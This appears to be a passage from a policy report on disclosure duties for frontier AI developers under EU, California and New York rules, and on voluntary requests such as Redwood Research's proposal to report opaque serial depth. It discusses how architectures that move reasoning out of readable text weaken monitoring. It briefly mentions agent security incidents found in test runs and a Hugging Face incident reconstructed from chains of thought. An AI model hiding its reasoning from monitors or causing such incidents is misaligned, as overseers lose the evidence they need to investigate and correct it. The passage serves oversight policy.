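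| Duty | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Does it become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Architecture, number of weights, training methods and training compute | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU information for other developers | Architecture, number of weights, and how the model works with other software | Companies that build products on the model | Not necessarily |
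| EU summary of training data | The main kinds and sources of data | Everyone | Yes |
| California safety framework and transparency report | How the company manages catastrophic risk, and what it found when it assessed a new model | Everyone | Yes, but with redactions |
| California summary on internal use | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models the company uses itself | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |

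The EU's documentation rules come closest to revealing whether a model depends on more than its weights. Developers of the most powerful models must describe, where applicable, how the system's software components fit together. An official who had this description and the number of weights could tell a large ordinary network from a smaller one inside an elaborate system. The law requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the public wouldn't learn the answer from them.

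The rules are also much less clear for a model that a company never sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under one of its explanatory passages, the duties also shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and that don't affect people's rights. Model 2 would be a difficult case because, if it writes code for Anthropic's products or creates training data for them, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that work is essential.

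California's law covers internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a summary of their risk assessments about every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But a developer could report a low risk without describing the architecture, the harness or the number of agents. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the general nature of the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

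New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Faster reports will help officials respond, but they are meant to describe the incident, not the model's design.

Lawmakers can also ask companies for information directly. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three security incidents, Rep. Casar's office said in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully answered questions about which models and tests the review covered, what prompts the models had received, and what their reasoning traces showed. Full answers would reveal much about how Anthropic runs its agents. But unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress can't force a company to answer.

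### Two requests for voluntary disclosure

Redwood Research has asked AI companies to be open about their models' opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through readable text. A company can calculate this before training a model, using only the architecture and its plans for running the model. Redwood considers the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure. It says it would also be useful to know roughly how depth varies in use, and the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well.

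That last figure would help address Greenblatt's worry about a "dial", because the depth in ordinary use wouldn't reveal unused capacity. Redwood also wants companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might inherit some of the deeper one's dangers.

Redwood calculates that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A reported depth of 200,000 would therefore be strong evidence of an unusual design. A depth of 15,000 would rule out very long chains of hidden reasoning but not a few loops. If a model already has many loops, however, the measure wouldn't detect a switch from exchanging text with other agents to exchanging internal states.

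A group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI asked for disclosure of the model, prompts and compute behind a mathematical result. If OpenAI named the model behind the 722 manuscripts, readers would know whether it was the same one that solved Navier–Stokes, and could test it if it later went on sale. The prompts would show how much help people gave the model. Compute figures would be most useful if they included failed attempts.

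Neither request would be enough by itself, because a network's depth doesn't show how many agents worked on a proof, and total compute doesn't show whether the network repeated its layers. Both requests also rely on companies to report honestly, so an inspector would have to check the figures against the servers' records.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep some details secret, since competitors could use a full description to avoid repeating failed experiments. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. American companies and the US government have accused Chinese companies of copying reasoning this way, and it's harder to copy reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

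Security is another reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how a laboratory gets its agents to find software flaws could help attackers do the same. Keeping the architecture secret might also make stolen weights a little less useful.

Companies may also stop inviting outside investigators if they find the investigations too burdensome. Wijk and colleagues say they considered this when they negotiated redactions with OpenAI, though they stand by their conclusions. The compromise gave the public far more information than it would otherwise have had, but OpenAI still decided which details about its model to remove.

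The safety argument for disclosure is strongest for changes that make models harder to monitor. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face incident. If a new architecture moves more of the reasoning out of the text, future investigators will have less evidence, and regulators would need to know about the change beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry standard with technical specifications, because competitors might go further even if OpenAI limits itself. Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more about Astra's architecture.

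These arguments don't apply equally to every detail. OpenAI could state whether Astra loops its layers without publishing the code or the training methods. Looping has been in the research literature for years, so confirming it would do little to help competitors build such a model. They would learn that the method works at Astra's scale, though, which could save them some expensive experiments. If OpenAI disclosed only a single figure for depth, competitors might not learn even that.

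It's also hard to argue that the number of agents or tokens must always remain secret. OpenAI announced both in September to explain its success on Navier–Stokes, which shows that it can publish figures for test-time compute when it wants to. A month earlier, it had removed the agents' budgets from the METR team's report. Those budgets may have been more sensitive, since budgets for routine tests could reveal more about a model's normal running costs than the total for one exceptional project.
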